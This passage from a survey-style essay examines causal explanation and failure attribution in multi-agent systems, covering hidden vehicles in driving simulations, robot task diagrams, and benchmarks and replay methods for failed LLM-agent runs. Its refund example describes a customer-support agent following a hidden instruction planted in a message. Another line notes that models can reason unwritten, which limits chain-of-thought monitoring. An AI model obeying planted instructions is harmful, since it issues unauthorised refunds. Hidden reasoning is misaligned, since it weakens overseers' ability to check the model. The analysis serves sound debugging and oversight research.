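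One way to check a plausible explanation like "vehicle 0 stopped because vehicle 1 stopped" is to change something and see whether vehicle 0 still stops. Suppose that while the building blocks vehicle 0's view, it stops only if vehicle 1 does, and that vehicle 1 stops only for vehicle 2.

| Change | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops | Stops |
| Remove vehicle 1 | Absent | Drives on |
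| Make vehicle 1 drive on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Remove vehicle 2 | Drives on | Drives on |
| Remove vehicle 2 but make vehicle 1 stop anyway | Stops | Stops |

The explanation passes the test, because vehicle 0 drives on if vehicle 1 is absent. But removing vehicle 2 has the same effect, and the explanation doesn't mention vehicle 2. A more cautious investigator who holds vehicle 1's behaviour fixed while removing vehicle 2 gets the result in the last row and may conclude that vehicle 2 is irrelevant.

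Vehicle 2 influences vehicle 0 only through vehicle 1, so it is not a confounder. Vehicle 1's effect on vehicle 0 is real, and the explanation is incomplete rather than confounded.

The gap still matters to a passenger who wants to know what vehicle 0 will do next time. In two of the study's other scenarios, vehicle 0 comes to the same kind of crossroads and another car stops on the main road, but vehicle 0 drives on because the stopped car has left it a gap. A passenger who had learned that vehicle 0 stops when other cars stop would wrongly expect it to stop in both scenarios.

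### Questions for a simulator

Gyevnár, Lucas and their co-authors built a system called AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation) to explain such decisions. It gives a language model the log of what vehicle 0 observed and lets the model run experiments in a simulator. In each of up to ten rounds, the model sends one query, receives the result as text and drafts an explanation. It writes a final version at the end. The model can choose from four queries:

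- *remove* takes a vehicle out of the simulation from the start.
- *whatif* makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time.
- *add* puts in a new vehicle with a starting point and a destination.
- *what* returns what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

Removing vehicle 1, or making it drive on, only confirms the incomplete explanation. Removing the hidden vehicle 2 would expose its role, because vehicle 1 would no longer stop. A *what* query about vehicle 2 might also work, if the simulator returns results for vehicles that vehicle 0 couldn't see. But the model can query vehicle 2 only if it already has information that the vehicle exists.

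The *add* query doesn't require that knowledge. If the simulation contains only what vehicle 0 had seen, vehicle 1 has no reason to stop, and the model can add a car behind the building to test whether vehicle 1 then stops. If the simulation already contains vehicle 2, adding a second hidden car would probably change little.

An earlier version of the paper by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) includes a sample log that matches this junction. Vehicle 0 begins to slow down at step 73, and vehicle 2 first appears in the log 1.35 seconds later, at step 100. The user asks about the stop at step 130, so by then the model has a record of vehicle 2 as a clue. At its recorded speed, vehicle 2 would have been about 14 metres further back at step 73, where the building would have blocked vehicle 0's view of it.

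This late entry can lead to a different mistake. "Vehicle 0 stopped to give way to vehicle 2" refers to the right car, but it relies on hindsight, because vehicle 0 began braking before it could see vehicle 2. A full explanation needs to include both other cars, since vehicle 0 inferred vehicle 2's presence from vehicle 1's stop.

### Better explanations on average, but not of hidden cars

The AXIS evaluation used ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five involved ordinary driving, two had a vehicle that behaved irrationally, and three had a hidden vehicle. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 22 questions. (The paper's text lists o1 instead of o4-mini, but its results are for o4-mini.) As a baseline, each model also explained the scenarios from the log alone, without the simulator.

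Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's description and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to predict vehicle 0's destination and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options for each.

With the simulator, average correctness rose by 0.23 to 0.64 points for all five models. The judge's accuracy in predicting the destination rose by 14 to 23 percentage points for four models and did not improve for DeepSeek-R1. Predictions of the next manoeuvre improved for two models and got worse for three.

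Some of the gain in correctness may be due to selection. The averages use AXIS's best round for each question, chosen partly by its correctness score, while the baseline had only one attempt.

The simulator did not solve the problem of hidden cars. Although the prompts warned the models that hidden vehicles might make the log incomplete, Gyevnár and colleagues report that the models either failed to find the hidden cause or assumed that every vehicle except vehicle 0 was hidden. The earlier version of the paper gives correctness scores for each scenario, averaged over all rounds instead of taken from the best one. In the first of the three hidden-car scenarios, vehicle 1 blocks the view of a parked car and then changes lanes to avoid it. The second is the junction described above, and the third has the building on the other side.

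| Model | Parked car: without → with simulator | Building on the left | Building on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.00 → 3.00 | 4.50 → 3.42 | 2.50 → 2.31 |
| o4-mini | 4.00 → 4.57 | 3.50 → 3.75 | 3.00 → 2.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.00 → 5.00 | 2.50 → 2.00 | 2.00 → 2.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.00 → 4.62 | 4.00 → 3.50 | 3.00 → 2.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 → 3.75 | 4.00 → 3.58 | 2.00 → 2.45 |

Correctness fell in 10 of the 15 comparisons. Each score without the simulator averages only two answers, so the individual changes are weak evidence, but the general improvement does not appear here. DeepSeek-V3's perfect score for the parked car suggests that a model can sometimes find a hidden cause this way.

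Irrational drivers caused a similar problem. The models never tried making a vehicle break the rules of the road, apparently because they assumed that everyone follows them.

All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones may well be better at inferring a hidden car, but they would still depend on what the log and the simulator contain. If vehicle 2 had turned off before it reached the junction, it would never have entered the log, and even a very capable model could only have guessed where to add a car.

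### Why the visible car wins

AXIS grew out of CEMA, which Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. CEMA uses statistics to choose causes, whereas AXIS uses a language model. To explain an action, CEMA rewinds to a point before it and simulates 100 ways events might have continued. It then fits a simple classifier that predicts from the vehicles' behaviour whether the action happens again, and gives the strongest predictors as the explanation.

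CEMA needs a probabilistic model that can simulate the other vehicles and a list of features chosen by its designers, such as whether a vehicle accelerates or stops. In the tests, the vehicle whose behavior CEMA explained could observe everything relevant except the other drivers' goals. Under those conditions, in four scenarios, CEMA found the causes that experts had given. In a study, 200 participants rated its explanations about as highly as good human-written ones.

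Its way of ranking causes would favour vehicle 1 even if vehicle 2 were on the list of features. Suppose vehicle 2 is present in half of the simulations. Vehicle 1 always stops for it and also stops in 20% of the other simulations, perhaps to let a passenger out. Vehicle 0 stops whenever vehicle 1 does. Vehicle 0's stopping then has a correlation of 1 with vehicle 1's stopping and 0.82 with vehicle 2's presence. A classifier with both features can predict perfectly from vehicle 1's stopping alone, so training is unlikely to give vehicle 2 much weight.

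Something similar happened in one of CEMA's tests. A car stopped on the main road to give way to an oncoming car, and vehicle 0 used the gap to turn without waiting. The user asked how vehicle 0 knew that this was safe. CEMA's explanation was that the first car was turning left and had stopped. It left out the oncoming car, although nothing was hiding it.

### Robots without a shared clock

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) addresses a different gap. When robots act separately, each robot's log lists its tasks in order, but without a shared clock it is often impossible to tell which of two robots finished its task first.

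For example, suppose robot 1 clears an obstacle and then rescues a victim together with robot 2, which then checks the stairs. Robot 3 fights a fire. The rescue appears in the logs of both robots 1 and 2, so we can tell that robot 1 cleared the obstacle before the rescue and robot 2 checked the stairs after it. But robot 3 could have fought the fire at any point.

Their algorithm turns such logs into a graph called a Hasse diagram. It creates a node for each task, labels it with the robots that completed the task, and draws an arrow from each task to the next one in the same robot's log. It then deletes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant. Two tasks with no path between them have no known order.

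The method can use these diagrams to answer questions such as "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?" For each diagram that includes the rescue, it finds the tasks whose order relative to the rescue is unknown and stores them in an "uncertainty dictionary". It then computes the shortest logical formula that separates the points where the rescue happens from the others, treating the uncertain tasks as completed. The final answer uses "must" for conditions with a known order and "may" for uncertain ones. Here, the answer might be that the robots must clear the obstacle before the rescue and that somebody may need to put out the fire. The method can also answer questions about why robots don't do a task and what they do after one.

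"May" therefore covers only tasks that are in the logs but have an unknown order, not things that nobody recorded. The researchers know what the uncertain tasks are, just as they know the masked features in EXPOSURE.

### What "complete" covers

Boggess and colleagues prove that each diagram is correct and complete in the appendix to their preprint, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). A diagram is correct if no path through it puts a robot's tasks in a different order from the robot's log, and complete if, for every robot, some path contains its whole task sequence. The result follows from the construction, because the algorithm adds an arrow for every consecutive pair of tasks in a log and removes an arrow only when another path already connects the pair.

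The theorem is about task sequences recorded in a single episode and doesn't guarantee that the diagram includes everything that influenced the robots. The method detects a completed task from rewards and changes in a robot's local state, so an event that changes neither can't enter the diagram. Incomplete traces of language-model agents cause the same problem.

The answers to questions are also limited to features selected in advance. Before computing the formula, the method uses domain knowledge to select features that might be relevant, so a cause outside that set can't appear in the answer, even as a possibility.

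An unrecorded cause can also make a "must" misleading. Suppose a caretaker always unlocks the room with the obstacle first and the room with the victim later. Robot 1 then clears the obstacle before the rescue in every episode, and the method could report that the obstacle must be cleared first. An operator might send more robots to clear the obstacle to speed up the rescue, but the rescue would still have to wait for the caretaker. The "must" describes the order in the logs, and only an experiment or knowledge of the building would show whether the rescue depends on clearing the obstacle.

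Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds. The robots could see up to four cells in each direction in the pressure-plate world, where they open doors for each other, and one cell in the other three. The baseline showed a separate graph for each robot. The last two columns count the conditions in answers to "when" questions.

| Environment | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in diagram | Nodes in baseline | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions |
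|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 |
| Pressure plate | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 |

Each diagram covers one episode and each baseline covers 100, so the difference in size is less impressive than it looks. In search and rescue, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so one diagram gives a user a clear picture of only a single run. The warehouse answers make clear that no order is known, but it is hard to see what an operator could do with 153 things that may be necessary.

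In a study, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams' summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. They rated the new summaries higher on completeness but not on the other six measures, which included understanding and trust. A second study with 21 participants tested the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions. Participants predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with the new method for all three types of question. They also rated it higher on all seven measures and took no longer to respond.

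These results show that people can understand and use "may" conditions, but not that the explanations identify the right causes. The second study also gave the new method an advantage, because some questions were about which tasks *could* happen next and the baseline listed only the certain ones.

### Messages that seem to do nothing

Robots can fill some gaps in their views by messaging each other. In *What are you saying?*, Meli, Morasso and colleagues trained three simulated robots to reach three targets without colliding. The robots learned what to send as well as how to move, and each robot's message was an extra input to the others' networks.

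The researchers first used integrated gradients, an attribution method that moves an input step by step from a neutral starting point to its actual value and adds up the changes in the network's output. The method attributed the robots' movements mostly to the robot's own velocity and the position of a target, with no significant attribution to the messages. Someone who saw only this result would probably conclude that the robots ignore each other's messages.

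They then ran a causal discovery algorithm on recordings of the trained robots. Such an algorithm links variables that still help to predict each other once the rest are known. It linked different robots' messages to each other and, for two of the robots, linked each one's messages to the other's position and velocity. Those two robots were heading for neighbouring targets, so Meli and colleagues conclude that the pair used messages to avoid collisions.

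An explanation that relates only current inputs to current actions can miss the influence of a message. The message may change the reply, which changes a later movement, or it may change each movement by an amount too small to stand out but large enough to matter over many steps.

The discovery result is not conclusive, though. A message can affect where another robot goes only by changing some action along the way, so the two findings are compatible only if messages have such delayed or accumulated effects. Otherwise, the links must have another source. The algorithm assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two of the recorded variables. If one does, it can link two robots' messages in the same way as the two vehicles' braking. The paper also shows attributions for only one of the three robots. A more direct test would replace the messages with random ones during a run and check whether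 the robots move differently.

### Do popular test environments require agents to reason about hidden things?

Researchers usually test explanation methods for multi-agent systems in standard simulated environments. Many of these environments restrict what each agent can see, but the missing information may not matter for the task. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) checked 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks.

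They trained agents with memory and agents that could use only their current observation, with ten training runs for each setup. If memory doesn't improve the results, the current observation was probably enough. They also measured whether one agent's history and current observation help predict a teammate's action beyond what the teammate's own information predicts.

| Benchmark | Memory improves results | Teammate's information helps predict actions |
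|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple navigation and signalling) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 (combat) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (several agents control one robot body) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (cooking) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 |

Memory significantly improved the results in only 43% of the scenarios. The two versions of Overcooked show why it is useful to also measure how relevant teammates' information is. The first version is fully observable, and the second adds information that only some of the agents have. Teammates' information was far more relevant in the second version, even though memory still didn't help.

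A negative result can also reflect the training method. Hanabi is a well-known test of reasoning about hidden cards, but the standard algorithms in the study failed to make good use of memory in it. Better agents might still need memory there.

Good results in the first version of Overcooked therefore don't show that an explanation method can handle hidden information, because the method could leave out the past entirely and lose little. But agents can learn to use memory even in an environment that doesn't require it. Tessera and colleagues found that the trained agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, including the 21 where memory brought no significant benefit. Explaining what such an agent does still requires its whole information state.

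Tessera and colleagues also measured whether an agent's past helps to predict a teammate's next action once the teammate's own past is known. It did in 30 scenarios, and at one point they call this a sign of "genuine causal influence". That claim is too strong because the measure leaves out the teammate's current observation. If a hazard lasted for several steps and the two vehicles took a new reading at each step, the measure would be above zero even if they ignored each other. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that their measures capture statistical dependence and not causation.

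The three robots in the messaging experiment had the same task as Simple Spread, one of the MPE scenarios. Memory helped in Simple Spread, and teammates' information mattered more than in the other two MPE scenarios, so it is a reasonable place to study communication. The four grid worlds that Boggess and colleagues used are not among the 37 scenarios. The robots in those grid worlds see only a few cells around them, but nobody has shown that what lies beyond those cells affects how well they do. Training the same robots with and without memory would be a simple first check.

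## How much does a missing record cost when a team of language-model agents fails?

Researchers can measure how much harder a gap in the record makes it to find the fault in a team of language models. They save everything the agents received and produced, hide part of it, and check how often an investigator still finds the fault.

An agent in such a team is a language model with a role, such as planning or searching the web, and usually some tools. Its information state at each step is the text the surrounding software sends it, which can include instructions, the task, messages from other agents and the results of earlier searches. Anyone can read this text afterwards if someone saved it.

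### One agent, one step

Failure attribution means naming the agent responsible for a failed run and the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed automating this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and built a benchmark for it called Who&When. They define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Naming one agent and one step is cruder than assigning degrees of responsibility, as is done for Dec-POMDPs, but it gives a developer a place to start.

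Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these, 126 come from teams that the program Captain-Agent assembled for particular tasks, and average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, and average about 52 steps. In the original tests, the best agent accuracy was 53.5% and the best step accuracy was 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is the coarser measure because one agent may act many times, so a judge can name the right agent even after picking the wrong step.

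The Who&When logs contain the user's question and the agents' outputs in order. For the Captain-Agent teams, they also include the agents' prompts and tools. They do not include the exact text that each agent received at each step.

Suppose a search agent correctly reports that a museum closes on Mondays, and a planning agent then books a visit for a Monday. The planner may have ignored the warning, or the software may have cut it off when passing on the search results. The agents' outputs are the same in both cases, but the first needs a better planner and the second needs a software fix. *CoLFA* (2026) makes the general point that judging a step requires knowing its inputs, which may be spread across other agents' records.

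### The same failures with less of the record

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, TraceElephant, that does include the inputs. They placed a program between each system and its language model to save every request and reply. Of the 380 runs they collected, 220 failed: 85 by Captain-Agent, 91 by Magentic-One and 44 by SWE-Agent, which repairs software. SWE-Agent is a single agent, so for its runs the "responsible agent" is a component such as the planner.

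Three people with at least a year's experience of developing such systems labelled the failures from the complete traces. They first worked independently, then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and then reviewed some of each other's labels. In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Chen and colleagues also write that they divided the traces evenly among the three annotators, so it is unclear how many traces more than one person labelled independently.

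Unlike Who&When, they define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the decisive step is the failed check. Under the Who&When definition it would be the invention, because correcting that would have saved the run. The right answer for the same run can therefore depend on the definition. Failure is hardly ever strictly inevitable, because a model might still give an unusual reply, so the annotators also had to use their judgement.

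To measure how much the record helps, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to attribute the failures with and without two kinds of information. The inputs are the text each agent received. The metadata describe the whole run, including the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design. GPT-4o either read the whole trace at once or worked as an agent that could look up individual steps. In both cases it also had the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results.

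| Available to the judge | Reading at once: agent | Reading at once: step | Looking up steps: agent | Looking up steps: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outputs only | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The comparison is fair because the failures, labels and judge are the same in every row. Removing the inputs and metadata lowers the better method's agent accuracy by 12 percentage points and its step accuracy by 13 points.

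In the abstract, Chen and colleagues describe this as an improvement of up to 76%. That figure is the relative gain in step accuracy, (0.30 − 0.17) / 0.17, which they give as 76.5% in the published version. In one passage they call it a 76% drop, but the drop from 0.30 to 0.17 is 43%.

The inputs and the metadata are more useful together. Adding the inputs raises step accuracy by 6 points when the metadata are missing and by 11 when they are present. This makes sense, because knowing what an agent was supposed to do makes it easier to tell whether it misused a message.

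The last row is close to the published results for Who&When, where the same judge model identified the correct agent 51% to 54% of the time and the correct step about 13% of the time. The last row's setting may be slightly harder, because a judge given neither the inputs nor the metadata, which both contain the task instruction, may not have seen the question. Who&When does record it.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures (about 39 of the 184 cases) from the outputs alone. They give one example, in which they restored the missing inputs by running the system again, but don't explain how they arrived at the percentage. If the estimate is right, some of the benchmark's labels may be doubtful, unless its annotators had information that the logs lack.

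### Seven in ten steps are still wrong

A step accuracy of 0.30 means that the judge, given the full record, found the right step in about 66 of the 220 failures. Given only the outputs, it found the right step in about 37 and missed it in about 183. The full record removed about 29 of those mistakes, or about one in six. Missing records limit this judge, but most of its mistakes must have other causes.

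One is the judge, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024; a more capable model might get more out of the same trace. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested three models as investigators of failed runs. The models worked from the text alone, as agents that could read files, or in a sandbox where they could run code. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, agreed with people almost as well as people agree with each other, but how much the sandbox helped depended on the model. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to a faulty task.

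As judges get better at reading the evidence, missing records should cause a growing share of their remaining mistakes, because a judge that never misread the evidence would go wrong only where evidence was missing.

A fuller record is also longer, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that accuracy tends to fall as traces get longer. It proposes a filter that learns what normal runs look like and flags the unusual parts for the judge. Across six attribution methods on Who&When, the filter raised agent accuracy by 11.2 points and step accuracy by 7.7 on average. Directing these judges' attention within the existing record improved accuracy by more than half as much as adding the missing inputs and metadata did in TraceElephant, although the benchmarks and methods differ.

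Early mistakes are also hard to find. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A poor plan may cause no visible trouble until several agents have acted on it, and by then their failures are easier to notice than the plan.

The labels impose a limit of their own, since experts with complete traces did not always choose the same step. Even a complete trace can also lack the reasoning behind a step, because models can reason without writing it down, an ability that Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found to track improvements in pretraining closely in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

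### Running the failure again

A developer who has the system can test a suspected step instead of only reading about it. TraceElephant includes the software needed to do this. In the replay method of Chen and colleagues, the judge proposes up to three suspected steps and describes what each should have produced. The system then runs again up to the suspected step, where an altered input steers the agent away from the mistake. The judge then checks whether the next three steps go as expected.

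This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. Like AXIS with its simulator, the method can test only the suspects that the language model proposes. It also stops after three steps and doesn't check whether the task would have succeeded, because Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from the system's design and that one correction often wasn't enough to save the run. The small gain therefore doesn't show how much a more thorough replay could achieve.

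*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay to choose the step as well as to check it. The method, CAR, treats a run as a structural causal model. At step k, the agent's exact state sₖ consists of its instructions, tool descriptions and message history. The agent draws its action aₖ at random from its policy given sₖ, and the environment returns a result oₖ. At the end, a scoring function rates the outcome.

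CAR's basic intervention is to resample a step. It keeps all earlier steps as they were, has the same model choose again from the same state, and lets the run continue from there. It repeats this many times to estimate the probability of a bad outcome. If the failure nearly always recurs, choosing again at that step makes little difference.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose the model decides to refund in 40% of attempts and that the last two steps always follow from the decision. Resampling then gives:

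| Step resampled | Steps drawn again afterwards | Probability of a refund | Apparent effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 3 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | None | 1 | 0 |

Looking up the order in step 1 was harmless, but it appears to matter as much as the decision. This is because resampling step 1 makes the model decide again, and 60% of the time it decides differently. Shah calls this a confound of running forward.

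The point-of-commitment rule solves this by selecting the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is step 2, the last point where choosing again could have prevented the failure.

A weakness of the rule is that its answer can depend on the number of replays. Suppose the model refuses to issue the refund at step 3 in 5% of attempts. Ten replays would probably be too few to detect such a small effect, so the rule would still select the decision. A thousand replays would detect it, and the rule would then select step 3, even though choosing again there rarely helps.

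Finding the step doesn't always identify what to repair, either. The decision to refund was a response to the hidden instruction, and resampling leaves that instruction in place. For such questions, CAR can also force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model. Deleting the instruction from the history would show whether the refund depended on it.

### When two steps share the blame

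The point-of-commitment rule selects one step even when a failure needed two. CAR calculates Shapley values for these cases. It keeps some steps as they happened, resamples the others, and measures how much each kept step adds to the probability of failure.

Shah tested this on a simulated three-step model with planted causes, where the outcome is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each of the two goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The probability of failure is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if neither step is held at its mistake, 0.3 if one is, and 1 if both are. Each step's Shapley value is

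½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

CAR's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant third. Resampling one step at a time would instead give effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which add up to far more than the total to be explained.

This is a useful check because errors in the method would show up against a known answer. It doesn't show how often CAR finds the right step in real failures, and Shah reports no score on Who&When or TraceElephant. The simulated models have no missing causes, so the check doesn't cover replays that lack something that affected the original run.

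### A confound that a better record would not remove

The run-forward confound and a hidden confounder are different problems. In the refund example, the record is complete, but the lookup gets undue credit because the experiment redraws the decision along with it. Comparing the steps can correct for this, but not for a hidden confounder, because it is outside the record.

Making the agent choose again can get around some hidden confounders, as randomising the helper's decisions did, but only if the replay reproduces the conditions of the failure. Suppose an agent's search failed because a website was down. If the replay uses the live website the next day, when it is working again, the run succeeds whenever the agent repeats its search. CAR would then wrongly attribute the failure to the search step. Using the saved result for the same query would prevent this mistake, but there is no saved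 result for a query the agent didn't make the first time.

A faithful replay therefore needs more than a transcript:

- the complete input to every model call, including instructions, tool descriptions and message history;
- the model's replies, with the model version and its sampling settings;
- every tool call and its result, and a copy or simulation of the environment that can answer new calls;
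- the software that selects the next agent and decides what text to pass on;
- any other random or changing input, and the rule that counts an outcome as a failure.

Even then, the same request may not produce the same reply. Shah notes that a hosted model's output varies slightly depending on how the provider groups requests, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so CAR reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A model running alone on a local computer with a fixed random seed can repeat them exactly. CAR also excludes real tools with side effects, because each replay could repeat the effect, such as issuing another refund.

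### Causal graphs drawn from a log

Many investigators can't rerun the system. Two recent methods try to recover its causal structure from the log by having a language model draw a graph of which steps influenced which.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CHIEF. It divides a run into subtasks, summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links the steps that pass information to each other. A language model then writes down what each subtask should have achieved. CHIEF works backwards from the end of the run to find steps that fell short, and tries to separate original errors from those caused by earlier steps. It discounts errors that the team later corrected.

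*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also begins with suspicious steps. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one if a language model judges that the first was both necessary and sufficient for the second. It then writes a corrected version of the run and estimates how much each correction would improve the final answer. A language model predicts these results, so DCFA never runs the corrected steps.

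The table gives step accuracy on Who&When in percent. All the methods except random guessing had access to the correct answer to the task. CHIEF and DCFA each used six language models. FAMAS, an earlier method, reruns the failed task many times and looks for steps that tend to occur in failures.

| Method | Captain-Agent teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| FAMAS | 23.8 | 41.4 |
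| CHIEF, best model | 52.0 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF, average | 45.4 | 26.1 |
| DCFA, best model | 53.2 | 24.1 |
| DCFA, average | 44.8 | 20.7 |

The 14% that Shah cites as the state of the art is therefore out of date. CHIEF and DCFA are about equal on the short logs and CHIEF is ahead on the long ones, but they used different sets of models. On the long logs, neither matches FAMAS, which has the advantage of rerunning the task. This takes about 432,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) per failure, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

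These scores show that organising a log helps a language model find the step that annotators chose, but not that the arrows are correct. In one run, a team had to find the missing character in a piece of code. A web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator carried on at step 9, and an assistant made up the rest at step 12. From the same log, DCFA's first stage attributed the failure to step 9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and to step 12 with GPT-5. The second stage chose step 12 in both cases, but the graphs had differed only because the models interpreted the log differently.

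Both methods can also give wrong answers when a cause is missing from the log. CHIEF looks for an earlier step that could explain an error. If it finds none, it treats the agent's inputs as valid and attributes the error to the agent. This is safe only if the log contains every cause. In the museum example, the search result was correct and no recorded step damaged it, so CHIEF could attribute the missing warning to the planner when the software had deleted it. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may invent arrows and that they assume a single root cause, but they don't discuss causes missing from the log.

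DCFA's graph contains only logged interactions, so it can't represent an unrecorded cause. Wang, Wang and colleagues call the method "causal-inspired" and say they don't claim formal causal inference. This caution is appropriate, because asking a model whether one step would have happened without another gives a judgement about the text, which may not match how the team would have behaved.

A hidden confounder can mislead either method, just as the hazard misled the observer of the two vehicles. Suppose the software inserts an outdated price list into both a researcher's and a writer's inputs. The researcher quotes an old price, and the writer later uses the same one. Judging by the outputs, the writer seems to have copied the researcher's mistake, so a language model would probably draw an arrow between them and blame the researcher. If a developer then corrected the researcher, the writer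 would still use the old price. If the inputs were recorded, the developer could see the list in both agents' inputs.

Each label in Who&When names an agent and a step from the log, so the benchmark can't penalise this kind of error or credit a method for answering that the cause lies elsewhere. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that most attribution methods still assume one cause with one effect. They also describe AgentFail, a dataset that sorts root causes by whether they lie in an agent, the workflow or the platform that runs it. The outdated price list would belong under workflow or platform, and a benchmark with such labels could at least test whether a method can identify causes outside the agents.

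## What can still be said when the hidden factor cannot be recorded?

A developer who suspects an outdated price list can save the agents' inputs next time. That doesn't help with a log that already exists, and some factors, such as an expert's private impression of a task, can't be saved at all. The conclusions a developer can still draw depend on whether they have control over the agents, a long run with traces of the factor, a couple of rough measurements of it, or only the log.

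The helper robot is a convenient test case because we already know that its help raises the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. In its log, which omits how hard each task was, the success rate is 19 points lower with help than without it.

### Taking the choice away from the agent

If a coin flip decides whether the robot helps, the analyst gets the correct success rates, 72.5% with help and 60% without it, as in the simulator. The analyst doesn't need to list the hidden factors, because the coin flip is unrelated to all of them.

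Those rates are averages, though, and don't reveal the hidden factor. Help adds 20 points on hard tasks and 5 on easy ones, but the experiment would give the same result if all tasks were alike and help added 12.5 points to each. An engineer therefore couldn't use the result to find out where the helper is most useful.

Most questions about single episodes also stay open. With help, 27.5% of tasks fail, and anywhere from none to all of these might have succeeded without it. The range is narrower for successes. At least 12.5% of all tasks must succeed only because of help, and at most 40% can, since the other 60% succeed without it. So help was necessary for between 17% and 55% of the successes it accompanied. Changing one step in a replay of language-model agents is the same kind of experiment and has the same limits.

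Random actions can do harm, so an investigator may want to randomise only some decisions. If the log marks which decisions were random, they form a small experiment without confounding. Otherwise, much of the confounding remains. If coin flips replaced half of the helper's decisions, an unmarked log would still show a drop of 3 points, and the apparent effect would become positive only once about 60% were replaced.

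### Can a longer run reveal the hidden factor?

Investigators can sometimes infer the hidden factor from the agents' recorded actions. When both vehicles brake, there is a 98.8% chance of a hazard, and when neither does, the chance is 1.2%. When only one brakes, the chance is 50%, so the brake log doesn't help investigators tell whether there was a hazard in the cases where they would most like to know. Calculating these figures requires knowing how accurate the sensors are.

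da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested this idea with a method called CAE-PPO. In each episode, a hidden variable with two possible values decides which behaviour is best, and the agent gets an unreliable hint about it at every step. A recurrent network reads the episode so far, including actions and rewards, and estimates the variable. The agent then uses this estimate both to choose actions and to judge how good they were. The table shows success rates in percent.

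| Task | No knowledge of the variable | True value given | Value inferred by CAE-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better option, hints 65% right | 86.7 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| The same, hints 55% right | 60.1 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Crossing a grid by the safe path | 73.5 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| Blackjack with a biased deck | 78.3 | 98.7 | 99.2 |

The paper describes this as closing 101% of the gap. An inferred value can't contain more information about the variable than the true one, so the extra 1% must come from differences in training. The agent in the first column also had no memory, so some of the improvement may come from remembering hints, which an ordinary agent with memory could do too.

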